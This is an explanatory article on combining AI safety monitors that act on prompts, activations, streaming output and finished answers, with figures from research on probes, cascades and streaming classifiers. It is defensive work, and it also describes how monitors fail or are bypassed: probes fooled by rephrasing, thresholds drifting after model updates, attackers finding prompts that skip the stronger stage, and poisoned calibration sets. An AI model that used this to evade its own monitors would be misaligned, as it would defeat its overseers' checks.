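# Combining AI monitors that act before, during and after a model's answer

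## What each monitor can see, and what it can still stop

A monitor is an automatic check that scores a language model's input, internal activity or output for harm. AI companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a trained model to answer anyway. A monitor can block a request, cut an answer short, or send the exchange (the user's input and the model's answer) to a stricter check. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now run several monitors on the same traffic. Each monitor in the sequence is a stage, and the stages together form the stack.

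The reason to use more than one monitor is that earlier checks can prevent more but have less evidence. A check on the prompt can prevent the whole answer, but it has only the prompt as evidence. A check on the finished answer has far better evidence, but the user may have read the answer by then.

### One answer from start to finish

When a user types a question to a chatbot, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At this point a monitor can already read the prompt as plain text. If it flags the prompt, the operator can refuse the request and save the computation needed to generate an answer.

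A prompt is often poor evidence of whether the answer will be harmful. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks the harmless question of how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The paper's training data suggests that such cases are not isolated. Annotators labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses, and found 6,769 unsafe prompts but 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 unsafe responses must have followed a harmless prompt. The share was much smaller in a later dataset from *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), where only 160 of 12,837 harmful responses came from harmless prompts. Neither dataset is a sample of ordinary traffic, so the real rate is unknown. Some users also disguise harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that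 certain disguised requests get past a check on the prompt and often become detectable only once the model starts to answer.

Next the model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding text. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text, can score them before the model writes the first word of its answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe adds very little to the cost of running the model, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Running a second language model of similar ability over all traffic could double that cost.

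Still, a check that runs before the first token has no answer to inspect. The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time and a refusal the next, and the check cannot distinguish the two cases.

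A streaming monitor checks the answer repeatedly as it is written, so it can stop the answer partway through. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) produces a score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the output if the score gets too high. Li and colleagues report that their streaming monitor, after reading on average only the first 18% of tokens, came close to the accuracy of monitors that read whole answers. They also found harmful words spread roughly evenly through harmful responses, which suggests that stopping at that point would prevent most of them. This inference needs some caution because their labels are rough (every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful) and the one dangerous detail in an answer may come early.

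A system can generate a token before showing it to the user, and the operator's release rule determines when text is shown relative to the checks. The operator cannot take back text once it is shown, since the user may have read or copied it. Li and colleagues point out that if a monitor needs the complete answer, the operator must either show the text immediately and withdraw it too late, or make every user wait. Waiting is a serious drawback in a chat product, and Sharma and colleagues count a quick first token and continuous streaming among the conditions for a defence that a company could deploy. In their testing, an error in the software around the output classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

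For a model that acts as an agent, running code or sending messages, the equivalent line is between proposing an action and carrying it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with advanced hacking ability, describes monitors that can pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the agent continues. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

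An output judge is a classifier or language model that rates the whole answer once it is finished. It has the best evidence about a single exchange, provided it also reads the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe answers in coded language that look harmless unless read with the prompt. A later monitor therefore has more evidence than an earlier one only if it keeps the earlier evidence. The model's activations are also gone by this point unless the operator stored them. A careful judge is slow and uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI sometimes runs this reasoning asynchronously, so the user does not wait, and the company can still intervene if the verdict is bad.

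A monitor that acts after the user has the answer can still prevent much of the harm if the harm needs many answers. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A monitor that notices the pattern after three conversations would then still prevent most of the help. Such offline monitors can also outperform real-time ones because they can take longer and use more computing. Some harm only becomes visible across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the wider conversation can, and OpenAI has a safeguard that joins safety signals across conversations. The argument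 for monitoring after the answer fails where a little guidance is enough to cause harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker there, though it considers those threats less likely.

Each step down the following table adds evidence and takes away something that a check could have prevented.

| Moment | Evidence available | Harm a check can still prevent | Cost of a check | What it cannot see |
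|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt arrives | The prompt and earlier messages | The whole answer | One reading of the prompt, and a short wait if the model must hold off | The answer; the meaning of a well-disguised request |
| The model processes the prompt | The same text, plus activations | The whole answer | Almost nothing for a probe | Which answer the sampling will produce |
| The model generates tokens | Prompt, activations and the text so far | The unwritten rest, plus any text not yet released | Repeated verdicts for as long as the answer runs | How the answer will continue |
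| Text goes out to the user | Everything up to the latest token | Only what the operator still holds back | Delay, if text waits for a verdict | How the answer will continue |
| The answer ends | The complete exchange | The whole answer if the operator held it; otherwise only its further use in the conversation | A full reading, often by a large model | A purpose that shows only over several conversations |
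| Later conversations follow | Many exchanges from one user | Further help to that user | Storage and heavy computing, without time pressure | What the user does elsewhere or under another account |

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most monitors give each exchange a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, which depends on the traffic rather than the monitor.

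The base rate matters more than most people expect. Take a million exchanges of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. So there are about 1,090 alarms and only 90 of them are real, roughly one in twelve. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

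$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.0001}{0.9\times 0.0001+0.001\times 0.9999}\approx 0.083$$

Perfect recall would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which would be 100 in 1,100, or 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise the share to 47%. When harm is rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms.

How bad the thousand false alarms are depends on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm triggers a refusal, a thousand harmless exchanges end in refusal. If an alarm only triggers a check by a better monitor, that monitor has to check 1,090 exchanges out of a million, which takes little compute.

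Companies make this trade-off differently. OpenAI deliberately started with strict cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. It reports that they block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It also acknowledges that they cause friction for benign users, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The amount of blocked activity alone does not show how much of it was harmful, so it measures neither recall nor the false-positive rate.

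There are three common ways to combine monitors. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. Score averaging compares the average of several monitors' scores with a threshold. Under a veto rule, any monitor can block the answer.

### From face detection to chatbots

Cascades became well known through computer vision. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector built to find faces in images at video speed on an ordinary computer. It had to test every position and size at which a face might appear, and nearly all of these windows contained no face. The detector had 38 stages, made up of 6,061 simple comparisons of brightness. A window had to pass every stage, and the first rejection ended its processing. An opening stage with only two comparisons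 and a suitably low threshold kept all the faces in a validation set and discarded 60% of everything else. That stage let through far too many non-faces to be a useful detector by itself, but it was an excellent filter. On average, the full system computed about 10 of the 6,061 comparisons per window. A companion paper by Viola and Jones, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, reports that windows went through fewer than two stages on average.

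The test images had an even lower base rate than the example above, with 507 faces among some 75 million windows, or one in 148,000. At one setting the detector found 92.1% of the faces, about 467, with 78 false detections. Most of its alarms were real despite the low base rate because it raised only roughly one false alarm per million windows.

A cascade cannot recover a face that any stage has rejected. If each of 38 stages kept 99% of the faces that reached it, only 68% would survive to the end. Early stages therefore need very high recall and can accept many false alarms. The same reasoning applies to language models. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage sends about 10% of traffic onwards. That is tolerable for escalation, although refusing that much traffic would be absurd.

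Viola and Jones also tried a majority vote among three similarly trained detectors. At 78 false detections, the vote raised the detection rate from 92.1% to 93.1%, and they attributed the small gain to correlated errors. Monitors for language models also have correlated errors, or shared failures, where two monitors miss the same harmful input.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) already described a separate safety classifier as a classic method. They applied one classifier to both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If it flagged either, the bot gave a canned response or changed the subject, which amounts to a veto rule. They acknowledged that too many false alarms spoil the conversation, that the additional model needs computing power, and that anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier.

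Inan and colleagues, at Meta, then treated the two sides of the conversation as separate tasks. They argued that existing moderation tools failed to distinguish a user who asks for something from a model that supplies it. Their model, Llama Guard, handled both tasks, using differently worded instructions for each. The 2025 system from Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, used separate classifiers for input and output and ran the output classifier during generation, which increased computing by 23.7%. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put a probe in front of a language model so that the language model had to judge only about 8% of cases. They traced the design back to Viola and Jones.

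An answer keeps growing while the monitors run, so their order affects what each one can read and how much of the answer it can still stop. In the face detector, all 38 stages examined the same image, so their order affected only the amount of computation. The safety stack that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6 accordingly acts at different times: activation classifiers can interrupt an answer during generation, scans of certain conversations block unsafe outputs in real time, and automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

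## Reading the model's internal state before the answer takes shape

The most common kind of probe is the linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

The builder first picks a layer of the model and takes its activations for each token, a list *h* with 4,096 entries in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The probe has one learned weight for each entry. It multiplies every entry by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability of harm:

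$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the list had only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 1, and a constant of −1.5. The sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The probe would flag this request at a threshold of 0.7 and pass it at 0.9.

The builder finds the weights by running labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, storing the activations, and adjusting *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The model does not change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

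The probe's weighted sum takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume a more cautious 0.1% as an illustration, because the true figures are confidential. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The method needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed API do not have.

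The probes score each token, and these scores must be combined into one for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to average them, but then a short harmful passage barely affects the score of a long prompt. If ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used a moving average, in which each new token contributes half of the running score and everything before it contributes the other half. The final score is the highest value reached, which is 0.999 in this example. In their tests, the plain average did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. However, the people who wrote the test attacks had been working against other classifiers, so nobody had yet tried to beat these probes specifically.

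What a probe estimates depends on where its builder reads the activations and which labels they use. At the end of the prompt, a probe can estimate whether the request is harmful. After the first generated tokens, or partway through the model's written reasoning, it can estimate whether the model's answer to that request will be harmful.

### Harmful request or planned refusal?

A monitor can read the model's internal state at either of two places at the end of the prompt. Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens come between the user's last word and the model's first. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares the two places, the last token of the request and the last token of the template, in 15 open models.

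The researchers tested whether a score tracks the harmfulness of the request or the model's own decision to refuse it. The two usually coincide, so they used prompts that one model refused and another answered. If the scores reflect only an assessment of the prompt that all models share, they cannot match both models' decisions. The test statistic is zero for a shared score and 0.45 to 0.49 for a direct readout of how likely the model is to open with a refusal. It was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last template token, so the score at the template token partly follows the model's own decision.

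A monitor that detects planned refusals adds little to a stack of monitors, because it mostly flags requests that the model would have refused anyway. It misses the harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

The researchers also tested detection on 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The models refused 32% of the harmful requests. A linear probe at the last token of the request caught 31.5%, and a text classifier trained on the same examples caught 32.7%. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety model, caught 39.5%.

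A probe at the last template token caught 44%, but much of the apparent gain came from refusals miscounted as answers. The researchers had counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The probe at the last token of the request did have one real advantage over the comparable text classifier. With 2,000 training examples per class, it was better in all 15 models at ranking requests that came with a persuasive justification.

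These results are for single-token probes on models with at most 32 billion parameters. Probes that use every token of the prompt have done better.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 mostly short examples, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the long harmless prompts in their tests averaged over 900,000. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of long prompts containing a harmful request.

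A more flexible design, the attention probe, learns which tokens to count. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, giving *y*, and then computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

Here *v·y* is the token's harm score and the exponential is the token's weight. Real attention probes add up several such terms. This design still missed 88% of the long attacks, because hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens each get a little weight and together outweigh the few relevant ones.

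Using only the highest-scoring token instead avoids the dilution. A probe that does this, which the researchers call MultiMax, missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, presumably because a million tokens offer many chances for one stray high score. For further tests, they chose a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

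They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and found solutions similar to MultiMax by itself. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The table compares the main options. Its overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than misses.

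| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
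| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The design of the probe mattered much more than luck in training. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, which reduced the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average. A typical run of the best design had a weighted error 3.9 points lower than a typical run of the plain linear probe.

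The selected probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe missed fewer requests wrapped in known jailbreaks, while Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and half as many requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. A cascade combines them by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the higher one count as attacks, and only the uncertain ones in between go to Flash.

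The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The share of prompts sent to Flash may be lower than the 8% in the paper's main text, since an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting, which fits the stated cost better. Sending more prompts to Flash than at the best setting raised the error. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect in their two-stage system, which sometimes slightly outperformed its stronger stage alone. They attribute this to the stages making uncorrelated errors. They also warn that anyone who finds prompts that the probe scores as clearly harmless can bypass the stronger model.

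The selected probe still missed 8.6% of even the plain short attacks and flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied prompts, not answers. Their findings nonetheless informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, and the live service receives a different mix of prompts.

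### How a builder can tell that a probe is failing

A probe can score almost perfectly in testing because it has learned to recognise the dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But on two unseen datasets containing only harmful prompts, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of them.

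To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After a language model paraphrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

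This is strong evidence against probes trained on narrow data, but weaker evidence against probes in general. The harmless training sets probably contained few prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so the probes could learn to rely on phrasing. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones helps, but it can shift the false alarms to another type of text. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, probes trained this way handled alarming but harmless wording well. But at the threshold that suited those prompts, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

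Two easy checks can catch this before deployment. One is to train a simple word-count classifier on the same examples. If it does as well as the probe on new datasets, the activations add nothing. The other is to hold out pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and apply the probe to them without refitting. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) does this and also keeps the original threshold, which matters because a threshold can fail on new text even when the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Builders should also measure the false-positive rate separately for each type of harmless text, such as long documents or code, since an average can hide a type on which the probe is useless.

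Developers may update the model after deploying a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in the next public version of the model without changing the probe. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

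In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, it fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC, the usual summary measure of a classifier, never changed by more than 0.006. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change even when many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

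Their check needs no new labels. The builder stores a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model, and computes the mean *m* and standard deviation *d* of the scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, with Φ as its cumulative distribution, the false-positive rate at threshold *T* is about

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-m}{d}\right)$$

If scores are normally distributed, about 1% of them exceed a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the rate rises to about 9%. In tests across many layers of the first group of models, an alarm triggered whenever this rate doubled or halved caught 92% of the damaging changes and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaging changes.

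Setting the threshold again on the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target. Recall needs a separate check with labelled harmful prompts. The stored set also needs protection from tampering, because when 1% of it consisted of well-chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold let through more than 98% of harmful requests.

### After the first generated token

The first token of an answer often shows whether the model will comply or refuse. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the activations immediately after that token to predict how harmful the finished answer would be, rather than how harmful the request was.

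They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, write full answers to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three language models judged each answer, and only answers with a unanimous verdict entered the main experiments. ForeSight then works in four steps:

1. At each layer, it trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the activation entries with the largest weights.
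2. It groups entries that rise and fall together across the training prompts, and averages each group.
3. It joins the averages from all the selected layers, giving more weight to layers that predicted well on validation data.
4. A small neural network turns the result into a probability of harm.

On one benchmark this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and improved accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5% according to one of the paper's tables.

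The researchers report F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. ForeSight scored 64 to 79 on Llama and 72 to 83 on Qwen, and had the highest F1 in nine of ten comparisons. The methods it was compared with included safety models that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, but these had not been retrained for the task.

Some of these scores rest on very few harmful answers. On the benchmark HarmEval, only 9 of the 467 Qwen answers that the judges agreed on were harmful. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 94 answers in which ForeSight caught the only harmful one and raised one false alarm. That result gave an F1 of 83, ForeSight's highest. Llama produced far more harmful answers, so its scores are better evidence. When the researchers trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell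 to between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen.

The detector does not fully separate the answer from the request. It raises false alarms when a sensitive question gets a safe answer, and it misses harmful answers surrounded by disclaimers. The researchers also tested using the score to intervene in 25 cases where Llama had given a harmful answer. They drew a new first token whenever the predicted risk was high, and 17 of the new answers were safe. They did not report how many would have been safe with a new first token drawn at random, so it is hard to know how much the detector contributed.

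Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a related method called response-time probing, in which a linear probe reads the first few generated tokens and halts the answer if they look harmful. Mitra proposed it to counter an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which a check on the request alone may miss. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results, including those for the probe, unsupported.

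Mitra still stands by the theoretical argument that a defence which intervenes only when the activations at one layer look unlike a benign reference cannot catch an input whose activations resemble that reference. This is nearly true by definition, but the claim that the attack actually produces such activations is empirical and relied on the faulty experiments. Response-time probing is therefore a reasonable idea, but there is no reliable evidence for it yet.

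### Partway through the reasoning

Reasoning models write out long intermediate thoughts before they answer, which gives a monitor more time. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning can predict an unsafe answer. They gave harmful prompts from three benchmarks to five open reasoning models. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used each benchmark's own evaluator to label the answer safe or unsafe.

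With the full reasoning available, the probe reached an F1 of 69 to 74 on the three benchmarks for the main model, s1.1-7B, compared with 52 to 65 for the best monitors that read the text of the reasoning. The text is often misleading. In one example, the model noted that the task was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. The probe's advantage was smaller on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where some text classifiers beat it on a second measure.

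The probe is less accurate the earlier it reads the model's internal state. Its F1 score rose roughly linearly from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction needs about half the reasoning. An operator who stops the model at that point avoids generating the other half of the reasoning and the whole answer.

Every prompt in the study was harmful, so the probe only had to distinguish refusals from compliance. Signs that the model plans to refuse are therefore useful evidence here, although they would be a distraction for a monitor meant to detect harmful requests. The study also gives no false-positive rate for ordinary questions, which make up nearly all real traffic. The models had been trained to reason on mathematics and science problems, without further safety training, and up to three quarters of their answers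 were unsafe. A model that refuses most harmful requests would produce far fewer unsafe answers for training a probe.

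## Checking the text while it is being written

A streaming monitor has to judge an unfinished answer, but most safety datasets have labels only for finished ones. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that copying a harmful answer's label to every prefix of it (the text up to a given token) would teach the monitor to treat openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe.

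Another shortcut is to train a classifier on finished answers and run it again after every new token. Li and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter model. It correctly passed 93% of harmless answers when it checked them only once finished, but 63% when it checked them after every token, so it would have cut off more than a third of them. It still caught 98% of harmful answers. The extra false alarms probably occurred because the model had been trained only on finished answers.

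### Labelling every token

The direct remedy is to label the tokens. For FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 exchanges, Li and colleagues derived the rough word labels described earlier from a language model's verdict on each sentence. Their Streaming Content Monitor learns two tasks from this data. One output scores each token, and another judges the whole answer from its last token. If *a* is the probability that the answer is harmful and *t* is the highest token score, training also pushes up

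$$1-a+a\,t$$

The consistency score is only 0.28 when the whole-answer score *a* is 0.9 and the token score *t* is 0.2, because the monitor classifies the answer as harmful without finding a harmful token. Raising *t* to 0.95 increases the consistency score to 0.955. The builder removes the whole-answer output after training. Without the consistency term, the largest version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%.

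Those figures come from test answers in the same dataset. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average F1 of 74.5 for the same monitor on three other benchmarks. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes substantial noise in FineHarm's token labels and argues that a single token often has no stable label because harm depends on how words combine.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team that most later work uses as its baseline, gets its labels differently. The team generated several continuations from each prefix, used the share of unsafe ones to estimate where the answer becomes unsafe, and had a language model verify the result. Everything before that point counts as safe. This takes a lot of compute because every prefix needs several continuations and judgements.

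*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also uses token labels that start where the harm begins, in a training set of 584,575 English answers. It warns that a monitor can learn the vocabulary of a dangerous subject instead of the boundary between harmful and legitimate content. Such a monitor interrupts legitimate answers about weapons, drugs or self-harm.

### Learning from whole-answer labels

Fang and colleagues avoid token labels altogether. They start with a classifier for finished answers and argue that its activations already carry signs of risk at each token. To read them, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method, NExT-Guard, has four steps:

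1. Run labelled harmful and harmless exchanges through the classifier and record the highest value that each feature reaches in each exchange.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values for both groups, and give each feature *j* the score

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

3. Keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32.
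4. At each new token, multiply the current value of each kept feature by its score, add up the results, and stop the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold.

A feature that averages 3 in harmful exchanges and 1 in harmless ones scores 1 if both standard deviations are 1, but only 0.25 if they are both 4. The formula therefore gives higher scores to features that separate the groups reliably.

NExT-Guard reached an average F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks of model answers, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming monitor, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, its whole advantage comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and its rival 63.7. On the other two, NExT-Guard averaged about 82 and its rival about 84. The SafeRLHF result is also odd, because Fang and colleagues measured an F1 of 62 there for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, while Ant Group measured 90 on a benchmark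 with nearly the same name. The choice of examples or labels evidently matters a great deal.

Ant Group's SingProbe also learns from whole-answer labels, but it is a small probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. It reads activations from three layers and scores every token. During training, tokens with a higher predicted risk count for more, a variant of the weighting that Anthropic uses for its probes. In a harmful answer, the label therefore affects mainly the tokens that look harmful and has little effect on the harmless opening. In a harmless answer, training focuses on the tokens with the highest false risk scores and lowers those scores. Early predictions are mostly noise, so SingProbe weights all tokens equally until their scores begin to differ.

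### Checking sentence by sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer one sentence at a time, because a single token is often too little text to judge and checking only the finished answer is too late. The software splits the answer at punctuation into short pieces, about ten tokens on average. At each break, a four-billion-parameter model rereads the question and the answer so far.

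The model was trained on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, the set includes more prefixes that end near the first sentence with evidence of harm, so the model sees many examples from just before and just after that evidence appears. On the benchmark WildGuardTest, a version trained only on full conversations caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences. Adding the partial conversations raised this to 89%.

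SentGuard flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in WildGuardTest at some point while they were being written, and 15.2% of those in Safe-RLHF. Even 4.5% would be too high a false-alarm rate for a monitor that can trigger a refusal on its own, because harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic.

### Predicting the continuation

TheGPT-style opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions, but most ways of finishing it are harmful. Kavumba and colleagues trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the finished answer is likely to be from its opening, or prefix. For each selected prefix, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a safety classifier gave each completed answer a harm score between 0 and 1. StreamGuard's training target is the average of the 16 scores. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. An innocent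 opening gets a low target even if the original answer later turned harmful.

When the researchers used the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average, StreamGuard caught 95.1% of harmful answers in time, up from 92.6%, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless answers that contained alarming words, up from 4.5%.

StreamGuard gives its forecast as a single score. In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small streaming monitor scores every token. If it flags one, a second model writes a summary of what will probably come next, reasons about the full context and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both models flag it as unsafe.

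With GPT-4o as the protected model, the second check cut wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless prompts from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. This is a good trade, but those rates don't account for the text the model generates while the second check runs. At 50 tokens per second, a one-second check allows another 50 tokens, which reach the user unless the system holds them back.

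### Do they stop before the harm begins?

The published results use such different measures that they say little about which monitor is best. Each row below comes from different test data.

| Monitor | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% caught | 2.3% flagged | After 18% of the answer on average; no comparison with the start of harm |
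| NExT-Guard | F1 of 84.3, which covers both kinds of error | No separate rate | Similar to human-marked starts in 300 answers |
| SingProbe | F1 of 87.3, which covers both kinds of error | 0.01% flagged, on mostly maths, coding and factual questions | No alarm times, only how well scores separate harmful from harmless tokens |
| SentGuard | 90.5% caught within two sentences | 7.4% flagged | First alarm at sentence 1.7 on average, counted from the start of the answer |
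| StreamGuard | 95.1% caught | 4.5% flagged, all with alarming words | 92.6% caught by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| FreoStream | 12.5% of jailbreaks succeeded | 7.2% of sensitive prompts wrongly refused | None reported |

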